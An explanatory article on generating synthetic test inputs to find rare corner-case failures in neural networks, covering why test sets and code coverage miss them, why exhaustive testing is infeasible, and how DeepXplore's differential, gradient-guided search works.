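# Synthetic test inputs for finding rare failures in neural networks, and the limits of exhaustive testing

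## Corner cases and why ordinary test sets miss them

Synthetic testing of neural networks means generating artificial inputs and running a trained network on them to find the situations in which it fails. Engineers do this because the data they collect consist mostly of common situations, and a network that handles those well can still fail badly on a rare one. Self-driving cars are the standard example, but malware detectors and the language models behind chatbots have the same problem. Much of the vocabulary and some of the methods come from ordinary software testing, though networks differ from ordinary programs in ways that make one of the most familiar testing tools useless.

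### What a network is and how engineers test it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Take a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 brightness values. Its output is ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Between the input and the output lie layers of neurons. A neuron is one computing unit: it takes the numbers that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common choice of function replaces negative sums by zero and leaves positive sums alone, so that a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs

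a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The number a is the neuron's activation for that input. The weights w and the constant b are parameters, numbers learned during training. Large networks have millions of parameters, or far more.

Training sets a neural network's parameters automatically. It starts from random values and uses a collection of examples paired with the right answers, called labels. A cost function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the cost, moves each one a small step that way, and repeats. The trained network has something like rules for telling a 3 from an 8, but they exist only as numbers. Developers can influence these rules indirectly, by changing the training data or the arrangement of the layers, but they cannot read them as they would read a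 program.

To test whether the rules carry over to new examples, engineers commonly split the collected data at random, train on one part and count the correct answers on the other. Many keep a third part, the validation data, for tuning the settings of the training procedure, as *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes. MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, comes already divided into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that LeNet-5, a classic network of 268 neurons, reached an accuracy of 98.96% on MNIST, which is 104 mistakes in 10,000.

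An ordinary test set catches a network that has memorised its training examples and learned nothing general. But the score is an average in which every example counts the same, so misreading a can on the road lowers a self-driving car's score as much as misreading a pedestrian. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object that such an average is most sensitive to mistakes on common inputs and least sensitive to mistakes on rare ones. A system with 99% accuracy may have a severe weakness in the remaining 1%.

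### What counts as a corner case

A corner case is a rare input, or a rare combination of conditions, on which a system may fail even though it does well on typical inputs. Pei and colleagues give two driving examples. A Google self-driving car hit a bus because it predicted that the bus would yield, and under an unusual set of conditions the bus did not. A Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer that its software had failed to recognise as an obstacle because of a combination of individually unremarkable conditions: the trailer was white, it rode high off the ground, and the sky behind it was bright.

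That pattern underlies a distinction that Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) adopt from earlier work in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. An edge case has one condition at an extreme, such as very poor visibility. A corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. If each of these four conditions were present 5% of the time and they were independent, all four would coincide once in 160,000 moments. They are not quite independent, since rain slows traffic. Rare situations can thus arise from ordinary conditions alone, and these can combine in a great many ways.

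Researchers define "corner case" differently. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) applies the term to any input that makes a system behave wrongly, rare or not. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define it by the training data alone, as an input, with its label, whose probability under that data is close to zero. They have a good argument against lists of difficult scenarios drawn up by people, since one such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, while the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. Oddly, under their definition fog stops being a corner case once foggy images enter the training set, whether or not the network then handles fog correctly. For testing, both rarity and failure matter, because an ordinary test set will already contain frequent failures,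 and a rare input that the network handles correctly does no harm.

How rare a situation is also depends on scale. Rahmani and colleagues consider a situation worth attention if it will occur often enough across a full-scale fleet to be a problem, even if any one car would encounter it very rarely.

A failure mode is a group of failures that share one cause. A count of failures can be misleading because a thousand failing images may all belong to one failure mode. As Pei and colleagues note, anyone who has one image that a network gets wrong can make many others by changing it very slightly.

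### The odds for a random test set

Let a condition occur with probability p in each input, and let a test set hold n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance that the condition appears in the test set at all is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A condition that occurs once in 100,000 inputs has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in a random test set of 10,000, so about nine in ten such test sets would miss it.

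| The condition occurs once in | Chance that 10,000 random test inputs include it | Expected occurrences in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test set can therefore miss failures even if its queries perfectly resemble real ones.

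Even if the test set includes the condition, the resulting failure is easy to miss. One extra mistake in 10,000 inputs lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, and LeNet-5 already makes 104 mistakes. Nobody would notice the extra one without going through the errors one by one and recognising it as a sign of a more serious problem. Enlarging the test set is a slow remedy because a 95% chance of including a once-in-100,000 condition at least once requires about 300,000 inputs, and someone has to supply the right answer for each.

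Some applications need failure rates too low for an ordinary test set to confirm. Lohn (2020) calculated in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a system classifying ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet the mildest failure rate in the aviation standards, one failure in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers at the time made more than one mistake in a hundred, and even a perfect score on 10,000 test images could not have shown that a network met this target.

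All of this assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the network receives in use. Lohn points out that engineers almost always draw the test set from the same samples as the training data, but some inputs in use will differ from anything in those samples. If nobody photographed a street in snow, the test set can't reveal failures caused by snow, however large it is.

### Why statement coverage does not carry over

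Programmers faced the problem of rare failures long before neural networks. Their partial solution is to measure how much of a program the tests run, as well as whether the tests pass. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage, a stricter variant, requires the tests to take every decision in the program both ways. These measures are useful because tests can't trigger an error in a statement that none of them executes.

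*Code Coverage*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, uses the example of a small function that decodes text from web addresses, where a plus sign stands for a space and a percent sign introduces a coded character. The test input "a+b" gives the right result, but a record of the executed lines shows that none of the lines for percent signs ran, so the programmer knows which test to write next.

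Pei and colleagues use a more extreme case, a program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef. This base-16 number is one of 4,294,967,296 values that fit in 32 bits, so ten thousand random inputs have about one chance in 430,000 of including it. Yet a programmer would ordinarily write such behaviour as a branch that runs certain lines only if the input equals this value. A tester can then see from the coverage record that no test has reached those lines, read the condition above them, and expose the fault with a single test. Covering a line does not guarantee that it is correct, since it can run without error on one input and fail on another.

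Different inputs to a neural network usually run the same lines of code and take the same branches, even when they produce different answers. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why. In its basic form, a network's software performs a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every resulting number. The code does contain branches, but most of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes regardless of the input.

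Pei and colleagues measured code coverage for fifteen neural networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. Ten randomly chosen test inputs were enough to execute every line of each network's Python code. The 2019 *DeepXplore* article in *Communications of the ACM* adds that a single input was enough for most of the networks. An image classifier can therefore meet programmers' usual standard for testing, full line coverage, after processing one photograph.

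Pei and colleagues' counterpart to the 0xdeadbeef example is a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that is active for noses and another for the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, the fault lies in the weights that combine those two neurons, and random pictures will seldom activate both. No line of code deals specifically with red noses, so code coverage cannot reveal that the case is untested. Real neurons rarely have such clear meanings, as Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote. They proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, and on the same ten inputs their measure, neuron coverage, never went above 34%. This shows that a few inputs are not enough to reach full neuron coverage, but not that reaching it finds failures.

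### The parts of a synthetic test

If random samples miss the rare cases and engineers can't tell from the code where to look, they have to make test inputs on purpose. For example, Odena and Goodfellow trained a network to 98% accuracy on the MNIST digits, deliberately including careless arithmetic that could produce "not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result. No image in MNIST triggered the error, but in repeated runs their tool, TensorFuzz, quickly found inputs that did.

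The tool added random noise to existing images, called seed inputs. A generator is any procedure that produces synthetic test inputs, either by altering seeds, as this tool did, or by building inputs from scratch.

The next step is to check that the input is valid, meaning that it belongs to the task, so that a wrong answer counts as a failure. TensorFuzz required only that images be the correct size and that pixel values stay within the range of the training data. A digit under heavy noise can meet both requirements and still be illegible to a person. Legibility hardly matters in this experiment, because an undefined result is an error whatever the image shows, but it would matter a good deal if the reported failure were that the network had read a 4 as a 9.

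Testing also requires an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an answer is wrong. The oracle was trivial here, but for most tasks it is the hardest part, because people build these systems to answer questions whose answers they do not already have. Zhang and colleagues describe the lack of an oracle as a particularly bad problem in machine learning, and much of the research looks for ways around it.

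A coverage measure scores how much of the system, or of the range of possible inputs, the tests have exercised. TensorFuzz kept an input to modify further if its activations were far enough from all earlier ones. Many later tools run the same loop until they reach a chosen level of coverage or use up the computing budget. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the approach and identifies its underlying assumption, that tests with higher coverage are more likely to uncover errors.

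The experiment did not provide an estimate of future failures, and the number of errors found by a search cannot replace one. The search targets inputs likely to cause failures, so the share of its inputs that fail may be very different from the share that fail in ordinary use.

Engineers also generate synthetic data for training, which has different requirements from testing. Synthetic training data should improve the network, so it needs correct labels and a useful spread of examples, including many that the network already handles. A test input is useful if it exposes a failure or gives evidence that there is none. The same image can be used for both, but it must be used for testing first. Pei and colleagues added 100 of their failing digits to the 60,000 training images and retrained three networks. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of images from two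 other sources. After that retraining, correct answers on those 100 digits could show only that the networks had learned those examples. Checking whether the underlying failure mode is gone requires new inputs.

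## Why a large network cannot be tested on every input, and what Pei et al. said about it in 2019

Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input in a stated set. An engineer who could do this for a digit reader or a driving network would not need to search for rare failures, because the tests would include every corner case. Most networks have too many possible inputs for this, as simple multiplication shows.

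### Counting the inputs

Each pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image has one of 256 brightness values. With 784 pixels there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. The MNIST test set contains 10,000 of them.

Testing only the images that show a digit doesn't help much, even though almost all of the others are meaningless speckle. If every pixel in one clear picture of a 4 can change by at most one brightness level, nobody could see the difference, so each resulting image is still a 4 and the network should read it as one. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, a review of their own testing tools, put the number of such images at up to 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, which is too low. A grey pixel can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, so a picture made only of greys has 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴. Fully black and fully white pixels have only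 two options, because they can't go any further in one direction, so 2⁷⁸⁴ is the minimum, for a picture with no greys.

Testing 2⁷⁸⁴ images at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10²¹⁹ years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. That rate is also unrealistically high. On one graphics processor, Pei and colleagues needed about 120 milliseconds per image for VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, although that time includes a gradient calculation a plain test doesn't need.

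Some networks take measurements instead of pixels. The review article describes an aircraft collision-avoidance system that chooses a manoeuvre from quantities such as the other plane's distance, speed and angle of approach. Mathematically, each quantity can take infinitely many values. A computer stores it in a fixed number of bits, often 32, so the number of possible values is finite but still large.

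| What the network receives | Possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yes-or-no values | 1,024 | About a microsecond |
| A 7-by-7 black-and-white image | 2⁴⁹, about 6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 days |
| An 8-by-8 black-and-white image | 2⁶⁴, about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Three 32-bit numbers | 2⁹⁶, about 8 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 trillion years |
| A 28-by-28 grey image within one brightness level of a given one | At least 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶ | At least 3 × 10²¹⁹ years |
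| Any 28-by-28 grey image | 256⁷⁸⁴, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸⁷¹ years |

The number of parameters does not affect the counts in this table. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 tests to cover every input, whether it has fifty parameters or fifty billion; extra parameters only make each test slower. A network with few neurons can also have a very large input space. One of the Android malware detectors that Pei and colleagues tested has just 102 neurons, but its dataset describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, so the number of possible combinations has 164,162 digits.

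### What the size of the network adds

The number of neurons matters for a different reason. In a network whose neurons replace negative sums with zero and pass positive sums on unchanged, each input has an activation pattern, a string with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Inactive neurons contribute nothing, so for all inputs with the same pattern, the network reduces to the same linear formula, in which each output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) uses this fact to divide the input space into regions with one formula each.

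Activation patterns are a network's closest equivalent to the different paths through an ordinary program. A network of N neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns. LeNet-5, with 268 neurons, has at most 2²⁶⁸, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰.

*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that many patterns of active and inactive neurons may match no input. If one neuron is active only when an input x is above 1 and another only when x is below 0, no input can activate both. Ten neurons that all read the same single number can each switch on or off at one point, which divides the number line into at most 11 pieces, so at most 11 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns can occur.

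Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved something similar for whole networks. Before training, when the parameters are still random, the average number of patterns is at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. In their experiments, this limit also roughly held during training. For 268 neurons and two inputs, the limit is about 72,000 patterns, which a tester could work through. But for a digit reader with 784 inputs, it is 268⁷⁸⁴, far more than the 2²⁶⁸ on/off combinations of 268 neurons, so it doesn't narrow the count.

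A measurement in *DeepXplore* suggests that running only one input per activation pattern would eliminate very few tests. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of MNIST images in LeNet-5. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had about 46. Even two 8s therefore typically differ in some twenty neurons, and 10,000 test images probably have close to 10,000 different patterns. One test also would not settle the result for every input with the same pattern, because the linear formula they share can give the highest score to 4 for some of them and to 9 for others.

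A tester can read an ordinary program's code, even if the program has an enormous number of paths. In the web-address decoder described earlier, every character other than a plus or percent sign goes through the same line, so a test with "a" is good evidence about "b". A network has no such line to read. Pei and colleagues describe its rules as "mostly unknown even to its developers", and the review article places them in "millions of opaque weight parameters". With so many parameters, a tester has no good reason to skip any input, even though the parameters don't add to the number of inputs.

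### What the two 2019 papers claim

In the introduction to the 2019 *DeepXplore* article, Pei and colleagues call it "extremely challenging" to test networks with millions of parameters automatically and systematically for every corner case. This is more cautious than the claim the article is often cited for, that large networks cannot be tested thoroughly. Pei and colleagues also argue that two existing approaches, collecting and labelling real data and running simulations that ignore the network's internals, will reach no more than "a tiny fraction (if any at all)" of the corner cases, because the input space is so large (for example, all possible road conditions). Both statements appear almost word for word in the 2017 version, so they are not based on two further years of research.

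Pei and colleagues assume the "tiny fraction" claim to motivate building their tool. They don't count any network's corner cases or measure how many of them real data reach. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as one corner case. If every failing input is a separate case, the claim follows almost trivially from the arithmetic above. If a case is a whole failure mode, a network might have only a few dozen, and a decent test set might reach a good share of them.

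Pei and colleagues measured the share of neurons that ordinary test data activate, but this cannot replace the missing figure. The full MNIST test set activated 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks. In the PDF malware detectors, the ordinary test set activated every neuron, yet their tool DeepXplore found hundreds of inputs on which the detectors disagreed.

In the review article, Pei and colleagues describe a separate difficulty in deciding what to check the answers against. Completely specifying how a self-driving car should behave in all conditions would, they say, amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, which they call "computationally infeasible and not practical". They add that there is often no single right answer, since a car can safely take the same bend at several slightly different steering angles. They therefore conjecture that testing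 should concentrate on partial requirements, for example that a slight change of lighting must not change the answer.

"Computationally infeasible" often refers to a mathematical result about how long a calculation must take. The claim here rests only on a comparison with human drivers, not on such a result. The comparison is persuasive for driving, but it doesn't carry over to every task. For example, one line is enough to specify what a network that multiplies two numbers should do.

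The review article is more exact about enumeration than the DeepXplore article. Some sets of inputs are small enough to check completely, such as all the distinct images produced by rotating one picture by up to five degrees. Others, such as the 2⁷⁸⁴ images, are finite but too large to check.

Pei and colleagues concede in both papers that testing cannot show that a network is free of errors, and they list this as a key limitation of DeepXplore's search. In the review article, they admit that their testing tools can't guarantee to find every error even for one image and one kind of change. They also point out that all existing tools, including those that produce proofs, check properties only around individual inputs and don't cover the rest of the input space.

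The statement "large networks can't be tested" combines several claims. One is that nobody can enumerate all the possible images, which is indisputable arithmetic. Another is that nobody can write a complete specification of driving. This claim rests on a separate argument, because an engineer could run a network with ten binary inputs on all 1,024 combinations and still not know which answers were right. Neither claim implies that testing cannot be systematic. Pei and colleagues write that networks "must be tested systematically", just like traditional software, and they present DeepXplore as a way of doing it.

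Systematic testing needs a rule for choosing tests and deciding when to stop. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys dozens of such rules for ordinary programs. One is statement coverage, which a programmer can fully satisfy while running a tiny share of the possible inputs.

### Dijkstra on the presence and absence of bugs

The same counting argument is half a century older than the papers on neural networks. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

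His multiplier could now be tested on every input. At a billion tests a second, this would take 208 days on one machine, or five hours on a thousand machines working in parallel. For the network, a thousand machines would only reduce the time from 3 × 10²¹⁹ years to 3 × 10²¹⁶.

Dijkstra also explained why every possible multiplication matters, even though the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform. Similarly, a digit reader will receive only a tiny share of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, but an engineer who wants a guarantee has to cover all the ones it might receive.

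Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. In another essay, *On the reliability of programs*, he explains that the programmer studies the internal structure and reasons that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. He therefore thought programmers should write programs simple enough to allow this reasoning. He had little faith in automatic test-case generators, which some of his contemporaries recommended as a remedy for unreliable software.

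Training a network produces a program whose logic nobody wrote and nobody can follow, which is nearly the reverse of what Dijkstra wanted. Researchers can still use the network's structure, by calculating with its weights, to prove properties of limited regions of inputs. Dijkstra doubted that testing could guarantee the absence of bugs, but he accepted that it can be very effective at revealing them, so a generator that finds thousands of failures is useful by his standard. Zhu and colleagues begin their survey with his dictum, then observe that testing had since become indispensable to software engineering.

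### When a finite set of tests would be enough

The dictum has exceptions. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne notes that tests prove a function correct on any finite set of inputs they cover completely, whether that set is every possible input or a stated part, such as every date within 10,000 years of today. Covering those dates would take about 7.3 million tests. In all other cases, the tester needs some reason to believe that the tested inputs represent the untested ones.

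Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out what such a reason must provide. They proved that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing tests has two properties, which Zhu and colleagues set out. The rule is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies the rule or fails every one. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the rule would reveal it. Suppose that a program passes one such test set but still contains an error. Because the rule is valid, the program would fail some other permitted test set. Because the rule is reliable, it would then have failed the first set too, which contradicts the pass, so the program contains no error.

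The theorem is correct but hard to use. According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties for programs in general.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, examined the more practical idea of dividing the inputs into classes and testing one input from each. This works perfectly if every class is homogeneous, meaning its members either all succeed or all fail. They showed how to construct such classes by grouping inputs according to both the right answer and the answer the program actually gives.

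Grouping a digit reader's inputs by the correct digit and the digit the network outputs makes a hundred classes. In ten of them the network is right, and in the other ninety it makes a particular mistake, such as reading a 4 as a 9. The network is perfect exactly when those ninety classes are empty. Testing can't prove that they are, however many 4s the network reads correctly, and if someone could prove it another way, the tests would be unnecessary. Hamlet and Taylor call such a division "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing".

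The remaining option is to make assumptions about the program and state them. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, treats these assumptions as explicit hypotheses that, together with passing the tests, imply the program is correct. The stronger the hypotheses, the fewer tests are needed. A tester who assumes nothing has to try every input, while one who assumes the program is correct doesn't need to test at all.

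For a network, a natural hypothesis is smoothness: similar inputs get similar scores. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, and suppose that no score can change by more than L times the largest change in any pixel. If the winning score on a tested image leads the runner-up by m, the answer cannot change until some pixel has changed by at least

r = m / (2L),

because in the worst case the winner loses half of the lead and the runner-up gains the other half. One test then settles the network's answer for every image whose pixels are all less than r away. With finitely many tests, close enough together, a tester could cover the whole input space.

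Even if r were a quarter of the full brightness range, which is optimistic, each test would cover only half of each pixel's range. Covering all images would still require at least two settings per pixel, or 2⁷⁸⁴ tests. Smoothness helps much more when a network has few inputs. With three inputs and an r of 1% of each input's range, about 125,000 tests are enough.

The tester also has to know L, and passing tests can't establish it, because the network's output may change abruptly between the tested inputs. Changes too small for people to see can alter a trained image classifier's answer, and one driving network that Pei and colleagues tested steered correctly on a photograph of a road but steered into the guard rail on a slightly darker copy. A trustworthy value of L has to come from analyzing the network's weights, which is already a kind of proof.

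The review article relies on the weaker hypothesis, usual in machine learning, that what a network learns from representative data will carry over to other data from the same source. Pei and colleagues write that guarantees for individual inputs "should hopefully also generalize" in the same way. If so, tests on a representative sample can help estimate how often the network fails, but they cannot show that it never fails, because a network that fails on one input in a million is still consistent with the hypothesis.

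## How DeepXplore generates failing inputs

DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues presented in 2017, starts from ordinary inputs and changes them until networks built for the same task give different answers. Nobody has to supply the right answer, because if one network classifies a picture as a car and another classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong.

DeepXplore uses differential testing, which gives the same input to several systems built for one task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Programmers had already used this method on C compilers and PDF viewers. With neural networks, a computer can also calculate, for every pixel at once, how a small change would affect a network's output, so DeepXplore can adjust an image to produce a disagreement instead of waiting for one to occur.

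### The search, step by step

The tool needs at least two trained networks and a set of seed inputs, which can be unlabelled. It then works as follows.

1. Take a seed to which all the networks give the same answer, c.
2. Pick one network at random, Fⱼ, to push away from that answer.
3. Pick at random a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Calculate the gradient of an objective with respect to the input. This is a list with one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that pixel became brighter.
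5. Alter the gradient so that the next step respects the constraints on valid inputs.
6. Multiply the altered gradient by a step size s and add it to the input.
7. If Fⱼ now gives a different answer from the others, save the input, record which neurons it activated and go to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the changed input.

The run ends when the saved inputs reach a chosen level of neuron coverage. DeepXplore uses much the same calculation as training, except that it adjusts the example and holds the parameters fixed instead of the other way around.

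The objective in step 4 is

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to the answer c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron. The objective rises when the other networks hold on to c, when Fⱼ lets go of it, and when the neuron becomes more active.

A higher weight λ₁ makes the search focus more on lowering Fⱼ's confidence and less on preserving the other networks' predictions. The weight λ₂ sets the importance of activating unused neurons relative to finding a disagreement. Pei and colleagues chose both weights by trial, mostly using 1 for λ₁ and 0.1 for λ₂.

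The step size s considerably affects search time for some networks. On the photograph classifiers, the average time to the first disagreement fell from 9.3 seconds at s = 0.01 to 1.06 seconds at s = 10, then rose to 6.66 seconds at s = 100. Small steps take many rounds, and large steps can jump back and forth over the target.

The last setting is the threshold t above which a neuron counts as activated. Raising it makes neurons harder to activate. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero can also be hard to activate. If its sum is well below zero, small changes to the pixels leave its output at zero, so the gradient gives no direction to follow.

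The gradient gives information only about inputs close to the current one. The search can therefore stall even when the networks disagree on inputs further away, so a failed search does not prove that no such inputs exist.

### One step on the red car

Pei and colleagues illustrate the method with two networks that classify pictures as cars or faces, using a picture of a red car as the seed. To follow one step with invented numbers, suppose the picture has only three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Network A gives "car" a probability of 0.90 and network B gives it 0.80. The tool selects B as the network to push away from "car". It also selects a neuron to activate, whose current activation of 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.25. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the objective is 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

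The next table gives the rate at which each quantity changes as a pixel becomes brighter.

| Pixel | A's "car" score | B's "car" score | The neuron | Gradient of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −1.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = +0.6 |

With a step size of 0.1 and no constraint, the tool would darken pixel 1 by 0.10 and pixel 2 by 0.04, and brighten pixel 3 by 0.06. B's score would drop to about 0.66, A's would barely change, and the neuron's activation would rise to about 0.14.

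Now suppose the tool may only change the lighting of the whole picture. It averages the three gradients, gets −0.27, and darkens every pixel by 0.1 because the average is negative. B's score falls to 0.69 and A's to 0.88. The neuron falls back to 0.08, so some progress is lost because of the constraint. Both networks still classify the picture as a car, and the tool calculates a new gradient from the darker picture. If the scores kept changing at the same rates, two more steps would take B to 0.47 and A to 0.84. B would then classify the picture as a face, and the tool would save a darker picture of a red car that only A classifies correctly.

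### Keeping the inputs realistic

If the gradient could change any pixel in any way, the result might no longer show a car at all. Pei and colleagues therefore restricted the changes to images in three ways:

- **Lighting.** Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, as in the example.
- **One rectangle.** The tool may change pixels only inside a single small rectangle, which it can place anywhere. This imitates something blocking part of the camera's view.
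- **Small dark patches.** The tool picks several tiny squares and may only darken them, which imitates dirt on the lens.

The malware detectors needed different rules, because a change must not break the program. An Android app comes with a manifest, a file that declares its components and the permissions it needs. The tool could add manifest entries but not remove them, and it could not change the app's code, so the app should still behave as before. A detector classified one malicious app as harmless after the tool added entries that included one for Bluetooth. For PDF files, the tool followed limits from earlier research on how far each measured feature could change.

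These rules cover only a small part of what happens to a real camera. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2019 *DeepXplore* article and name the shadows of other objects as an unsolved case. Snow and rain are also a problem for this method, because it is hard to calculate a gradient for "more snow". The experiments are even more limited, since all the image results except a gallery of examples come from lighting changes alone.

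### What the search found

Pei and colleagues ran the tool on three networks for each of their five tasks, with 2,000 randomly chosen test inputs as seeds each time. The networks ranged from 52 to 94,059 neurons.

| Task | Networks | Neurons | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 52; 148; 268 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
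| Steering a car | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Malware in PDF files | Three detectors of different depth | 402; 602; 802 | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Malware in Android apps | Three detectors of different size | 402; 102; 212 | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

These numbers were startling in 2017. Adjusting the brightness of nearly any photograph could make the networks disagree about it. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of the number of disagreements. LeNet-4 was slightly more accurate than LeNet-1 on the MNIST test set, yet DeepXplore found almost twice as many disagreements for it. But the table gives only the number of inputs, which nobody sorted into failure modes.

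The best-known example is the darkened road photograph described earlier. A steering network correctly turned left on the original but turned right, towards the guard rail, on the darker copy. Although the test used still photographs rather than a moving car, the right turn is hard to justify.

Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore generates one failing input per second, on average, on a laptop with a graphics card. With the best settings, finding the first disagreement between networks took 0.05 seconds for PDF files, 0.17 for digits, 0.5 for steering, 1.06 for photographs and 5.8 for Android apps. They also found that the first disagreement is harder to reach than later ones, which may be why some of these times exceed the one-second average.

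Counting all of these as failures assumes that the label the networks agreed on for the seed is correct, since the tool isn't given the true label. If three digit classifiers all label a certain 4 as a 9, and a slight increase in brightness makes one of them label it correctly, the tool will record that correct label as the failure. This won't happen often with networks that are about 98% accurate, but it can happen on seeds that all the networks mislabel in the same way.

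DeepXplore also needs the networks it compares to differ enough. Pei and colleagues trained variants of LeNet-1 and counted the steps the tool needed to find an input on which each variant disagreed with the original. When the training sets differed by one image in 60,000, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average. Changing the design had a much larger effect. Adding one filter (a group of neurons that detects one pattern across the image) to each layer reduced the average to 70 steps, and adding four reduced it to 19. The search may therefore find nothing when an engineer compares a network with a lightly updated version of itself.

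### What the coverage term adds

Pei and colleagues included the neuron term because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in slightly different forms. To test this, they ran the digit experiment three times with the term (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0).

| Run | Average distance from the seed, without and with the term | Disagreements, without and with the term | Neuron coverage, without and with the term |
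|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 | 66.7% → 67.8% |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 | 68.9% → 70.2% |

Adding the term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% but made the inputs 7% to 30% more varied by the article's measure.

However, this measure adds up the pixel changes between each generated image and its own seed, without comparing the generated images with each other. Since lighting was the only change allowed in this experiment, a larger distance mostly means that the tool brightened or darkened the digits more. That could expose different faults, or the same fault under a larger lighting change. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is weak evidence that the coverage term finds more failure modes. Later researchers tested more directly whether higher coverage finds more failures.

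### Retraining on the failures

In the retraining experiment described earlier, Pei and colleagues trained the three LeNet networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more with 100 generated digits than with 100 randomly selected images or 100 adversarial images, which contain changes too small for a person to see. They labelled the generated digits by a majority vote of the networks, so the procedure needed no human labelling.

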